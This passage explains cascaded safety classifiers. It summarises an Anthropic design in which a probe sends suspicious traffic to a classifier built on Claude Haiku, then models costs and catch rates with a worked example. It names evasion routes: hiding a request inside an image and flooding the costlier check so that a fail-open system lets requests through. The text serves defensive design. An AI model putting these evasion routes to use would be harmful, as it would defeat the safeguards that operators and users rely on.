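Cunningham and colleagues combine two text classifiers at Anthropic. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. This takes about 40 times less computation than running one large classifier on everything, but it refuses slightly more production traffic (0.050% instead of 0.038%).

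Suppose an image service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful. A cheap screen examines every request and forwards 55,000, including 950 of the harmful ones, to a check that costs 50 times as much per request and catches 90% of the attacks it receives. Compared with running the expensive check on every request, this cuts the total cost by a factor of 13 and stops 855 attacks instead of 900. At a 2% false-alarm rate, the expensive check would also wrongly block 1,081 harmless requests. The rate would probably be higher, because the harmless requests that reach this check are the ones that looked suspicious to the screen. At 10%, it would block 5,405.

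The main weakness is that nothing rechecks the requests the screening classifier clears, so an attacker only has to get past that classifier. One that reads only text would clear every request written in an image. An attacker can also send many suspicious-looking images to overload the more compute-intensive check. If the program lets requests through when that check times out, the overload disables the protection. Holding or refusing those requests is safer, but honest users will then have to wait or try again.

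Random spot checks are a poor way to find the harmful requests that the screen misses. In this example, the screen clears 945,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful. A random sample of 945 would contain none of those 50 about 95% of the time. As with a single guard, it is better to check requests that scored just below the threshold. To estimate the miss rate, the operator can regularly send known attacks of every expected kind through the live system and count how many the screen clears.
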